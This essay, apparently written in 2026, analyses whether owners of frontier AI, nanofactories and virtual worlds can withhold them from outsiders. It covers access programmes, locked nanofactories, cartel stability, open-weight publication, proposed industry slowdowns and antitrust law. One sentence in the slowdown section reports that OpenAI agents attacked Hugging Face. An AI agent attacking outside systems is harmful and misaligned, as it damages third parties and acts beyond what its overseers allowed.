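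Anthropic also has a possible conflict of interest, because it sells a security product, Claude Security, that runs on Mythos 5.2, and it decides which other security companies may use that model. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic turned down an applicant for competing with it. But this would be hard for an outsider to detect, since applicants couldn't tell whether they were refused for commercial or safety reasons.

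Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, makes a similar point about safety laws in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He believes many people in the industry are sincere about the risks. But OpenAI and Anthropic also have a conflict of interest, because rules that restrict their cheaper open-weight competitors would protect the two companies' sales.

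Letting the government decide who gets access does not by itself make the decision accountable. In June officials cut off every user of a commercial product with an unpublished letter that didn't explain their concern in any detail. Anthropic objected to the procedure more than to the power. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process. It has also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work of Glasswing. Either change would let rejected applicants complain to someone other than the model's owner.

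Neither would help outsiders who don't know what they lack access to. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it was already using a newer model internally, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and customers could not apply for access to that model.

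## Could nanomanufacturing or virtual reality be withheld more easily than AI?

An owner that keeps its newest AI model in-house could use it to develop other technologies, which might be easier or harder for outsiders to get than the AI itself. A nanofactory, if anyone manages to build one, could make copies of itself, so its owner might lose a monopoly as soon as outsiders got a single unlocked machine. Virtual worlds cost almost nothing to copy, but the company that runs one can still control the servers and accounts.

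### How a nanofactory would work

In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random in a liquid or gas. In 1981 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed holding them in exact positions so that they react only where the builder wants, an approach called mechanosynthesis, according to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*. Drexler first imagined microscopic machines called assemblers, but he and others later came to prefer a factory that fits on a desk.

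Drexler described such a factory in an exchange of letters that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Computers would control it, and conveyors would carry molecules to tiny devices that join them into small parts. Larger devices would join those into bigger parts, and so on up to a finished product. He reasoned that a machine whose moving parts are a million times smaller can do a million times as much work for its weight. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, imagined a home version about the size of a microwave oven that could make another nanofactory, among other products.

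### Could anybody build one?

In the letters, Drexler debated Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who thought assemblers were physically impossible. Smalley had argued that mechanical fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers, because the atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours while the machine moves the whole molecule.

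Smalley then made a better objection, that living cells do precise chemistry with enzymes, but enzymes need water and can't make silicon or steel. Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes. He argued that exact positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions, and that an engineer who got the wrong product could change the conditions or choose another target. In the last letter, Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and he doubted that mechanosynthesis could ever work reliably for more than "a very, very short list" of reactions.

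The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of American nanotechnology research, found no fundamental barrier to patterning surfaces atom by atom. But it judged that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient a molecular factory would be. It recommended funding researchers who could back the theory with experiments. Progress was slow, and GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found that academics still paid the subject little explicit attention.

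Some of those experiments have now been done. CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, described its microscope method in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* in December 2025. Five months later, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reported using the method to attach carbon atoms to silicon at chosen sites.

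They worked in a vacuum at −269 °C, with a flat silicon chip coated in hydrogen. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to expose a reactive site. A three-legged molecule below the chip held a pair of carbon atoms under an iodine cap. They knocked off the cap with a voltage, lowered the chip in steps smaller than an atom until the carbon bonded to the silicon, and then pulled the chip away with the pair attached. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. They arranged nine pairs in an X, and in other trials they attached a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms.

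The company can also remove atoms. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) started with a tool that left carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. After they replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs, it pulled out silicon in all 163 attempts. They used the modified tool to remove about ten atoms in an L shape.

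These results count against Smalley's objection in its strongest form. The reactions took place on dry surfaces in a vacuum, and the chip only had to move straight towards the molecule and back. But the list of reactions is still very short, and the error rate is far too high for a factory. If each step fails with probability p, the chance of completing n steps without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the 93 percent success rate for single carbon pairs, ten steps in a row would succeed about half the time. Phoenix and Treder's smallest building block contains a billion atoms. Placing them one at a time with an even chance of no errors would require fewer than one failure in 1.4 billion steps. Drexler calculated that a mature machine could do much better than that, but nobody has tested this.

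Error correction would make the task easier. Blue and colleagues sometimes removed a stray silicon atom that an earlier step had left on the surface, though they call this result preliminary. Other laboratories are trying different methods. Physics World's *Electron beams rearrange atoms in a 3D crystal* (2026) reports that an international team used an electron beam to move columns of atoms inside a crystal.

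CBN has published its method but has filed patents and treats the underlying data as its intellectual property. Academics can ask for the data, but the company decides whether to share them. So even at this early stage, a private owner controls part of what outsiders would need to check or repeat the work, although the Canadian government helped pay for it.

### A billion machines in a month

If a nanofactory and each of its copies make one new copy a day, one machine will become 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, in 30 days. Phoenix gave this figure to Open Philanthropy (2014), a grant-making organisation, assuming the machines had enough feedstock. *Molecular Manufacturing*, an online overview of the ethics, repeats his and Treder's estimate that this would be roughly one for every household in the world, but calls the case extreme.

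Nanomanufacturing could be harder to withhold than AI once someone gets hold of an unlocked nanofactory. Running a stolen AI model still requires scarce chips, whereas a nanofactory could also make the scarce hardware. Earlier monopolies lasted longest when they depended on specialised plants, but that protection disappears if a plant is small enough to fit in a home and can build another one.

The need for energy would slow the copying. Suppose, for illustration, that making one machine takes 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The half a billion machines made on the thirtieth day would then need more than six times as much electricity as the world generates in a day. If outsiders could get 1 percent of the world's supply, the doubling would stop after about 20 days, at around a million machines, and the billionth would arrive more than three years later. Even so, an owner trying to recover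 the machines would have around a million to find by day 20.

### The locked nanofactory

Phoenix and Treder wanted everyone to have a nanofactory but nobody to use one to make weapons. They proposed controlling the products instead of the machine. Each factory would contact a central controller before making anything, and would build only designs that carried the controller's cryptographic signature. A factory could copy itself freely, because every copy would have the same restrictions. A factory that lost its connection would permanently disable itself.

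The proposal leaves designers plenty of room to invent. They would combine ready-made blocks, each smaller than a bacterium but too large to do the chemistry that a new nanofactory needs. Software could approve most designs, and officials would examine the dangerous ones. Phoenix and Treder compare this process to how regulators already check drugs and electrical goods.

Phoenix and Treder proposed this lock for safety, but an owner could also use it for profit. The owner could attach a fee or licence condition to a design, or block its manufacture in certain countries. Even if billions of people had access to a nanofactory, whoever ran the controller would decide what each of them could make. Phoenix and Treder wanted a central authority to run the controller, but they did not settle how people could remove a bad authority.

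Phoenix and Treder thought the lock could be "virtually unbreakable". It would have to be, because anyone who broke it once could make unlocked factories and give them away. If there were a billion locked machines, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being broken into each year, the chance of at least one break-in within a year would be 63 percent. Programmers broke the encryption on DVDs in 1999, about three years after the first players went on sale, and DVD players, unlike these factories, can't build copies of themselves. The controller could disable a model with a known flaw, but not a machine that no longer responded to its commands.

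An owner can make people less tempted to break the lock by keeping prices low. A buyer will pay up to about c + qF for a licensed product, where c is the cost of an illegal copy, q is the chance of getting caught and F is the fine. If an illegal coat costs $5 to make and carries a 1 percent risk of a $2,000 fine, the owner can charge about $25. To charge more, the owner needs better policing or harsher punishment. Phoenix and Treder also warned that too much restriction would create a black market and encourage others to develop their own nanofactory, which would be far easier after the first had been built.

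An owner who has lost control of nanofactories might still control the materials they need. In *The (needed) new economics of abundance*, Burgess (2006) expected most raw materials to come from air and dirt, which nobody could monopolize. But CBN's experiments use up one specially made molecule for every pair of carbon atoms. If a nanofactory needed molecules like these, its users might depend on a supplier, as printer owners do for cartridges, at least until somebody designed a nanofactory that made its own.

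Energy is harder to monopolize because a nanofactory could presumably make solar panels. But both the panels and the factory need land. Land is therefore the safest asset to own, since no machine can make more of it where people want to live.

### Can people live in an economy of licence fees?

Critics use the term "artificial scarcity" for an owner's restriction of something that would cost almost nothing to provide. Burgess feared that companies would restrict nanofactories this way, because directors have a duty to shareholders and many rich people use wealth to measure their status against others'. He wanted governments to encourage or require cheap, broad licences before the owners became powerful enough to block them.

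This criticism is strongest after the owner has recovered the cost of a design. Before that, some exclusion may be needed for the design to be made at all. A patent is a compromise because it expires, but a lock that works through a central controller can remain in place after the patent has expired.

In his 2011 essay *Four Futures*, Peter Frase imagines an extreme form of artificial scarcity. In this future, machines do all the work and energy is nearly free, but a hierarchy survives. Everyone can use a replicator, the Star Trek machine that produces any object on request. But the company that supplies the replicator forbids customers to copy it and charges a fee for every item they make. Frase calls this rentism, because the owners live on rent from their designs rather than profit from other people's work.

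Frase's main objection to rentism is that people without jobs can't pay the fees. A few would still work as designers, marketers, lawyers and guards, but machines could take over much of that work too. Suppose outsiders pay the owners $100 billion a year in fees and earn $60 billion a year from them in wages. If the outsiders start with $400 billion in savings and have no other income, they will run out of money in ten years. The owners could keep the system going by giving back $40 billion a year, but then, as a group, they would gain no money from it.

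Each owner would also prefer the others to pay the $40 billion, so Frase expects them to resist a tax even if they need one. He then asks why owners who can replicate whatever they want would charge fees at all. One reason might be that no owner holds every licence, so each needs income to pay the others. Another is that fees preserve the owners' power over everybody else. For example, people who need money for tea will work as servants, and having many servants shows the neighbours how important an owner is.

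So a lock can't sustain scarcity by itself. The owner also needs people to enforce it, customers with an income and, as Frase points out, a public that accepts the arrangement as legitimate. Advanced AI would reduce the need for enforcers, because an owner could use surveillance software and drones instead of guards who might change sides. It doesn't obviously help provide customers with an income. But Frase's outsiders might own land or minerals that the owners want, and could then go on paying for much longer than ten years.

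### Who controls a virtual world?

A virtual world can be easier to copy than a nanofactory or easier to control, depending on where it runs. If it runs entirely on the user's headset, the user can give a friend a copy. A shared world runs on servers whose owner can refuse access, and much of its value comes from the other people in it, so an outsider who copies the software still lacks much of what makes it valuable.

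Volunteers have sometimes attracted players as well as copying the software. A group called Nostalrius ran an unlicensed copy of an early version of World of Warcraft, an online game whose owner, Blizzard, no longer offered that version. The copy had about 150,000 active players when Blizzard used its legal rights to get it closed in 2016. By then it had also shown that people would pay for the original, and Blizzard launched an official equivalent three years later.

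Headsets give a company another way to exclude people. From October 2020 Facebook, now Meta, required anyone with a new headset to log in with a Facebook account, so people could lose the use of a device they had paid for if Facebook suspended their account. Meta dropped the rule in 2022 after many complaints. A company can also shut down a virtual world, as Microsoft did with its social platform AltspaceVR in 2023.

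At present, though, nobody is keeping the public away from virtual reality. Meta launched its Quest 3S headset at $299 in 2024, and Apple launched its Vision Pro at $3,499 earlier that year. Meta's Reality Labs division, which makes headsets and smart glasses, lost about $19 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $2.2 billion. Companies in this position are trying to attract users. That could change if simulations became good enough that people needed them for work, school or friendship, because leaving would then be much harder.

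The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual objects are real, though made of data, and that people can lead meaningful lives among them. How these worlds are governed therefore matters. A company that runs one can make the rules, watch everyone and expel anyone, much like an autocratic state, and Chalmers thinks users may reasonably demand more of a say as they spend more of their lives there. Users can leave a bad world more easily than a bad country, but only if there is a good alternative and their friends come too.

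Users have sometimes helped govern virtual worlds. In the early 1990s the administrators of LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world, stopped settling its disputes and let users pass binding measures by vote. In 1996 the administrators announced that they were taking back the power to make decisions. The users could not stop them because the administrators still controlled the server.

### Goods that stay scarce

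Cheap virtual goods might satisfy outsiders enough that they would stop minding what the owners have. Someone who can spend every evening in a convincing virtual palace may not care much about living in a small flat. But virtual reality can't feed anyone or cure an infection, so people would still need a decent physical life. The table gives guesses about how far each technology could go.

| What people want | With a nanofactory | With high-quality virtual reality | What stays scarce |
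|---|---|---|---|
| A large house | Cheap building materials | Convincing rooms and views | Land near jobs and family |
| A famous painting | A nearly perfect copy | A perfect-looking copy | The original |
| A holiday on a quiet beach | Cheap equipment | A convincing beach | The real beach, without crowds |
| Food and medicine | Possibly cheap | No substitute | Land and energy, if production needs much of them |
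| Admiration | Little help | A larger audience | Other people's attention |

Admiration stays scarce because it involves comparison. If ten people compete to be the best musician in town, a machine that improves all ten still leaves nine disappointed. Frase takes this point from Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, in which nobody lacks material goods but people still compete for reputation, and those who are already popular gain popularity most easily. Virtual worlds could ease the competition by creating more communities, each with its own best musician, or intensify it if everyone watched the same few stars.

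An experiment by the philosopher Felipe De Brigard gives some reason to doubt that contentment with a virtual life shows that a person has enough. In a study published in 2010, he asked students to imagine learning that their whole life had been a simulation. Of those told nothing about their real life, 46 percent wanted to stay in the simulation, compared with 87 percent of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison. Answers to a hypothetical story are weak evidence of what people would do, but these suggest that a company could fill its virtual worlds either by improving them or by letting life outside them get worse. Outsiders who chose a virtual palace because they couldn't afford a home would be using it as a diversion, however much they enjoyed it.

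### What AI would change

The owners of the best AI could reach nanomanufacturing and virtual reality first. For nanomanufacturing, chemists still have to find reactions that work, design the tools and combine millions of parts into a machine, and an AI that did this well could save years. The same AI could generate endlessly varied virtual worlds. Burgess expected designs to become much cheaper as computers learned to program themselves, which would also help outsiders. Anyone with a good enough model could design their own coat instead of paying for a licensed one. But a locked factory would still make only signed designs, so an owner would have more reason to protect the lock than the designs.

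Outsiders whose AI was several months behind might rediscover the nanofactory itself, but it would probably take them longer than that. They would need vacuum chambers, microscopes and people who knew how to use them. Blue and colleagues' paper has 58 authors, all of whom work or worked at CBN. Better AI could replace some of their thinking, but the experiments would still take time. A short lead in AI could therefore become a longer lead in nanomanufacturing, especially if the owner kept its failures secret as well as its successes.

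If the owner's machines copied themselves daily during that lead, they would reach the limits of the energy supply within weeks, and the owner could use them to make more chips and train better AI. But control over compute is also one of the main obstacles for outsiders who want to train and run their own models. With an unlocked nanofactory that could make chips, they could overcome that obstacle too.

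## Can rival owners agree to keep outsiders out?

If several companies own the best AI, any one of them can sell it to outsiders without asking the others. Keeping outsiders out then depends on an agreement, which may be a contract or just an understanding. Companies with such an agreement resemble a cartel, a group of sellers who keep prices high by not competing. Every member profits as long as they all keep to the agreement, but each could profit more, at least for a while, by breaking it.

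### When an agreement can hold

Suppose, as before, that an AI subscription brings in the most money when priced at $50, a total of $2,500 a month. If two equal owners both charge $50, each earns $1,250. If one drops its price to $49, it takes nearly all the customers and earns almost $2,500. The other then cuts its own price, and in the worst case for the owners, the price war never ends and neither earns anything again.

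Whether cheating pays depends on how much an owner cares about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. Keeping to the agreement is worth 1,250 × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals 1,250/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth about 2,500. The agreement can therefore hold if δ is at least 0.5. With N owners, each earns 2,500/N by keeping to it, and the condition becomes

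2,500/(N(1 − δ)) ≥ 2,500, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

Ten owners need a discount factor of at least 0.9 to sustain an agreement. Larger groups are more fragile because each member gets a smaller share of the profit, while a cheater can still take the whole market. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee an agreement, since the owners could also keep competing.

Secrecy makes the agreement harder to sustain because a "period" lasts until the other owners notice the cheating and respond. If owners discount the future by 10 percent a year and catch a cheat after one year, δ is 0.91, just high enough for ten owners to sustain the agreement. If it takes two years, δ falls to 0.83 and the agreement fails. An owner could cheat unnoticed for a long time by selling its best model to a few customers under confidential contracts. The 10,000 owners in the pessimists' extreme case would have to catch and punish any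 cheat within about nine hours to sustain their agreement.

Real cartels work hard to check that their members keep to the agreement. In the early 1990s the main producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, fixed prices and checked on each other by exchanging monthly sales figures. The cartel collapsed in 1995, after an executive at one of the companies had spent more than two years recording its meetings for the FBI.

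Impatience lowers δ directly. An owner has little reason to protect profits in year five if it may run out of cash next year or expects the game to end. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that somebody gains a permanent lead, δ drops from 0.91 to 0.73, and at most three owners can sustain the agreement.

Two changes to the model make agreements easier to sustain. First, the owners might refuse to sell at all because exclusive access to the technology is worth A per period to them as a group. If the first owner to sell would earn R before the others followed, the agreement holds when δ ≥ 1 − A/(N × R). When A is twice R, ten owners need a δ of only 0.8. An agreement not to sell can therefore be more stable than an agreement to charge a high price, if the technology gives its owners a large enough advantage over everyone else.

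Second, an owner that breaks the agreement can't take the whole market if it is short of chips. If it can only double its sales, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to sustain the agreement, however many owners there are. But the chip shortage also weakens the punishment, because the other owners can't quickly serve everyone at a low price either.

### Selling access and publishing weights

The cartel model assumes that the owners can respond when one of them cheats. This is reasonable if the cheater sells outsiders hosted access. The other owners can match the offer until it stops being profitable, and if they all later agree to exclude outsiders again, they can close their customers' accounts.

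In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that model weights "cannot be withdrawn" once developers release them. The other owners could still punish a developer that published its weights, perhaps by refusing to rent it data centres, but people who had downloaded the model would still have it. The threat of punishment can therefore keep the model from outsiders only if it deters the developer from publishing.

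The threat of losing cartel profits also won't necessarily deter an owner from publishing its model's weights. Publishing them gives up sales, so extra profit from customers doesn't explain why an owner would do it. A company that has fallen behind may want to undercut the leaders' paid products. A chip maker sells more chips when more people run their own models. A government may want foreigners to depend on its country's technology, and some owners may want other people to have the technology.

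If one owner publishes an AI model, the others can still keep their lead by holding back newer models, because the published one will go out of date. Publishing a nanofactory design might do more lasting damage to an agreement, since outsiders with one unlocked, self-copying machine might need no further help from the owners.

### One defector is enough

Publication is irreversible, so exclusion lasts only as long as no owner publishes. Suppose ten owners each have a 5 percent chance of publishing in any year, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that none of them publishes in ten years is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. With three owners it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. For exclusion to have even odds of lasting a decade with ten owners, each owner's yearly chance of publishing would have to be below 0.7 percent.

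This is a good argument against the idea that a large group could keep a secret for generations, but it depends heavily on the owners acting independently. They read the same news, answer to the same regulators and may share the same fear of what outsiders would do with the technology.

Suppose instead that there are two equally likely worlds. In one, a law or a common fear stops every owner from publishing. In the other, each owner has a 10 percent chance of publishing per year. An owner's average chance is still 5 percent a year, but there is now at least a 50 percent chance that no one publishes, however many owners there are.

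| Number of owners | Chance that exclusion lasts ten years, independent decisions | The same, with shared conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 50% |

With shared conditions, adding owners hardly helps outsiders. What matters is which world they are in.

The number of owners can also mislead because exclusion depends on how many parties can share the technology without permission. If the American and Chinese governments each decided what their own companies may publish, there would in effect be two decision-makers. If each had a 5 percent chance per year of allowing publication, exclusion would have a 36 percent chance of lasting ten years, even with dozens of companies in each country.

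### The Open Weights letter

In July 2026, American companies had to take sides on whether governments should restrict open-weight models. Moonshot's plans to publish Kimi K3, a Chinese model nearly as capable as the best American ones, had alarmed officials in Washington. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two rivals were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

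They stayed united for about two days. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter on 24 July, hosted by Microsoft as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, arguing that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without training it themselves, protect customers from dependence on one provider, and help defenders find weaknesses. They also defended distillation as a widely used technique, but accepted that laws should deal with unlawful ways of extracting value from closed models.

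The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the three biggest absentees, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were the companies with the most to gain from a crackdown. But OpenAI signed by that evening and Google the next day, according to News Anyway. By 3 August there were more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only leading American developer that had not signed.

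Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good and agreed that they strengthen competition, but he disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

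He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Both would leave fewer developers with a frontier model to publish, so even without forbidding publication, they could protect the owners' lead about as well as a ban on publishing weights would.

The letter is evidence that owners have conflicting interests, particularly hardware owners and model owners. Nvidia profits when a hospital runs a downloaded model on Nvidia chips, and Anthropic doesn't. The letter is much weaker evidence that any company will release a frontier model's weights while its rivals withhold theirs. OpenAI gave up very little by signing, since it could oppose restrictions on other companies' weights while keeping its own best models closed.

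The Truthout essay *Big Tech's Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* adds the criticism that Nvidia and the three largest cloud companies all signed, and that anyone who uses an open model at scale will probably pay at least one of them. These companies favour giving away models, which makes their own chips and cloud services more valuable.

### Meta and the Chinese developers

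Meta has changed its position on open releases more than once. After years of publishing its Llama models, it was backing away from the practice by April 2026. In July it signed the letter, and in August it published the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer.

A company's chance of publishing therefore depends on whether it is ahead or behind, what it sells and what its chief executive thinks that year, rather than being fixed at 5 percent. Such changes of mind favour outsiders because they keep what they have already downloaded, as they did with Llama when Meta retreated from openness. Outsiders benefit less if a company publishes only when it is behind, because they then never get the best model from it.

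Chinese developers are the hardest for American owners to bring into an agreement. They answer to a different government, and they gain customers abroad by offering models that nobody in Washington can switch off. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights three days after the letter appeared. Fortune (2026) noted that Xi Jinping was by then making much the same case for openness as the American signatories.

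But Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best models that same month. If Beijing imposed such limits, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu might all stop publishing their models at the same time. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so outsiders depend on one government's policy more than one would expect from the number of developers.

### An agreement to slow down

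Four days after the first letter, employees of the leading AI companies published another, called Pacing the Frontier. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total soon passed 1,300. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. According to Notebookcheck, Meta's chief scientist also signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the statement as companies.

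*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) explains that the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to stop work, and they said competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both be better off cooperating but each does better by betraying the other. Sam Altman told reporters that pacing was in everyone's interest and that OpenAI had helped word the petition.

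On 12 September Amodei went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to keep up. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
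2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Neither reply endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns. So the leaders of the biggest American developers didn't all agree that the industry should slow down, let alone on how fast it should go.

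The third step looked even harder. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

An agreement to slow down is harder to enforce than an agreement to fix prices. Customers can see prices, but training runs are hidden inside data centres, which is why Amodei put the evaluators first. Retaliation may also come too late. Members of a price cartel can punish a cheater the next month, but if a company secretly kept going and reached a runaway lead, its rivals might never be able to retaliate. They would not be safe at any discount factor below 1, however much the companies valued future profits. Anyone who expects a rapid intelligence explosion should therefore expect a voluntary slowdown to be especially fragile when it matters most.

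### Would an agreement be legal?

American antitrust law treats agreements between competitors to limit output as one of the worst offences, and courts usually condemn them without considering the reasons behind them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause could be treated this way because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products. Even if a court did consider their reasons, it might not accept safety as a justification. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would endanger the public.

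The risk depends on the design. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions in *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal under which developers would stop work when a model failed a test for dangerous abilities:

- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. This raises little legal concern, because there is no agreement.
- The developers agree to pause together. This is the riskiest version.
- Each developer contracts with the same auditor, and all of them pause if any model fails. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failure would still hold back another's product.
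- The law requires the pause. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem disappears.

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective also make it look illegal, because commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties all help to prove that an agreement exists. The lysine producers' monthly sales figures likewise helped make their agreement effective and helped to prove it existed. An agreement loose enough to be clearly lawful is therefore probably too loose to be effective.

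The question reached a court within a week of Amodei's essay. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which made the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They will have difficulty proving an agreement, because publicly praising an essay doesn't commit a company to anything.

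*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called the bid "moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects similar doubts from other officials. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. The department's current antitrust head offered to meet any laboratory with a concern.

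These officials are right about some kinds of cooperation. In 2014 the two agencies said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law, and sharing a warning about a dangerous model behaviour looks similar. But that guidance doesn't cover an agreement about how fast to develop products, so the companies still had no clear answer to the question Amodei raised.

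### Safety measure or protection for incumbents?

The case for reading the slowdown as a safety measure rests partly on who supports it. The AI Futures Project has no frontier model to protect, and it favours pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as a way to reduce the risk of human extinction. Some employees want their companies to stop training new models. Anthropic has also made some sacrifices on its own. Amodei confirmed in November that it had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

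Critics suspect instead that a joint slowdown would favor the companies already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that small companies couldn't afford to comply with the rules that large ones would write. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. A joint slowdown could also save the leaders a lot of money. OpenAI, for example, could spend less on new models without losing customers if its rivals did the same.

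A person can sincerely believe in a danger and still profit from the remedy. The effect on outsiders depends on whom the rules slow down. When ability doubles every four months, a developer four months behind is half as capable as the leader. If only the leaders slow down, so that doubling takes them eight months, a developer four months behind is 71 percent as capable, and it would probably close some of the lag too. A slowdown for leaders alone would help outsiders catch up, but one that also stopped followers from training or publishing would preserve the leaders' position.

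It matters just as much whether the rules cover models that companies use internally. If owners delayed only their public releases, they could keep improving their private models while outsiders waited. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would address this. Among other rules, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. This would limit the use of AI that could give one owner a runaway lead. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases, since only a law could bind companies that refused to cooperate.

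The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, replied that Amodei's plan was "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape for their own benefit. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. A $10 million audit would equal about 0.03 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $35 billion, but half for one that takes in $20 million.

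Sacks also claimed that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the law to cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, as OhmyNews reports in *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. Frontier models use about 100 times as many. By his account, even a start-up that adapted an open-weight model of that size would probably have to meet every requirement. This is an opponent's description of private lobbying, so it needs confirmation. But the threshold is worth debating, because a law that began at 10²⁷ would slow the leaders and exempt most of their potential competitors. By early December Congress had passed neither version.

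## When do divided elites share power and technology with everyone else?

Owners who disagree with each other sometimes look for allies outside their group, as Nvidia did when it defended open-weight models. Political elites have gone much further. *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) estimates that 11.8 percent of British men could vote before 1832. By 1918 all men could, because parliaments full of wealthy men had passed four reforms. Researchers disagree about why those men gave up so much power, and therefore about when another elite might do the same.

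### Fear of revolution

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich extended the vote to prevent a revolution. Paying the poor to stay calm would have cost less, but they had no reason to believe the payments would continue once the danger had passed, whereas the vote let them set taxes themselves.

Suppose a poor family has 10 a year without help and 15 in a year when the rich pay as much tax as anyone could collect. After a revolution, which would destroy some of the wealth, it would have 13 a year. The family values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. Revolution is then worth 13/(1 − 0.9) = 130, and democracy, with the highest tax every year, is worth 150. If the rich keep power, they pay only when a revolution is possible. Let q be the chance of that in any year. Once a crisis has begun, their promise to pay is worth

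15 + 0.9 × (10 + 5q)/(1 − 0.9) = 105 + 45q

If a revolution is possible in only one year out of 20, the promise is worth about 107, and the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. If it is possible in seven years out of ten, the promise is worth 136.5, and money is enough. (In between, the outcome is harder to predict, because families who expect to get the vote in the next crisis may accept money in this one.)

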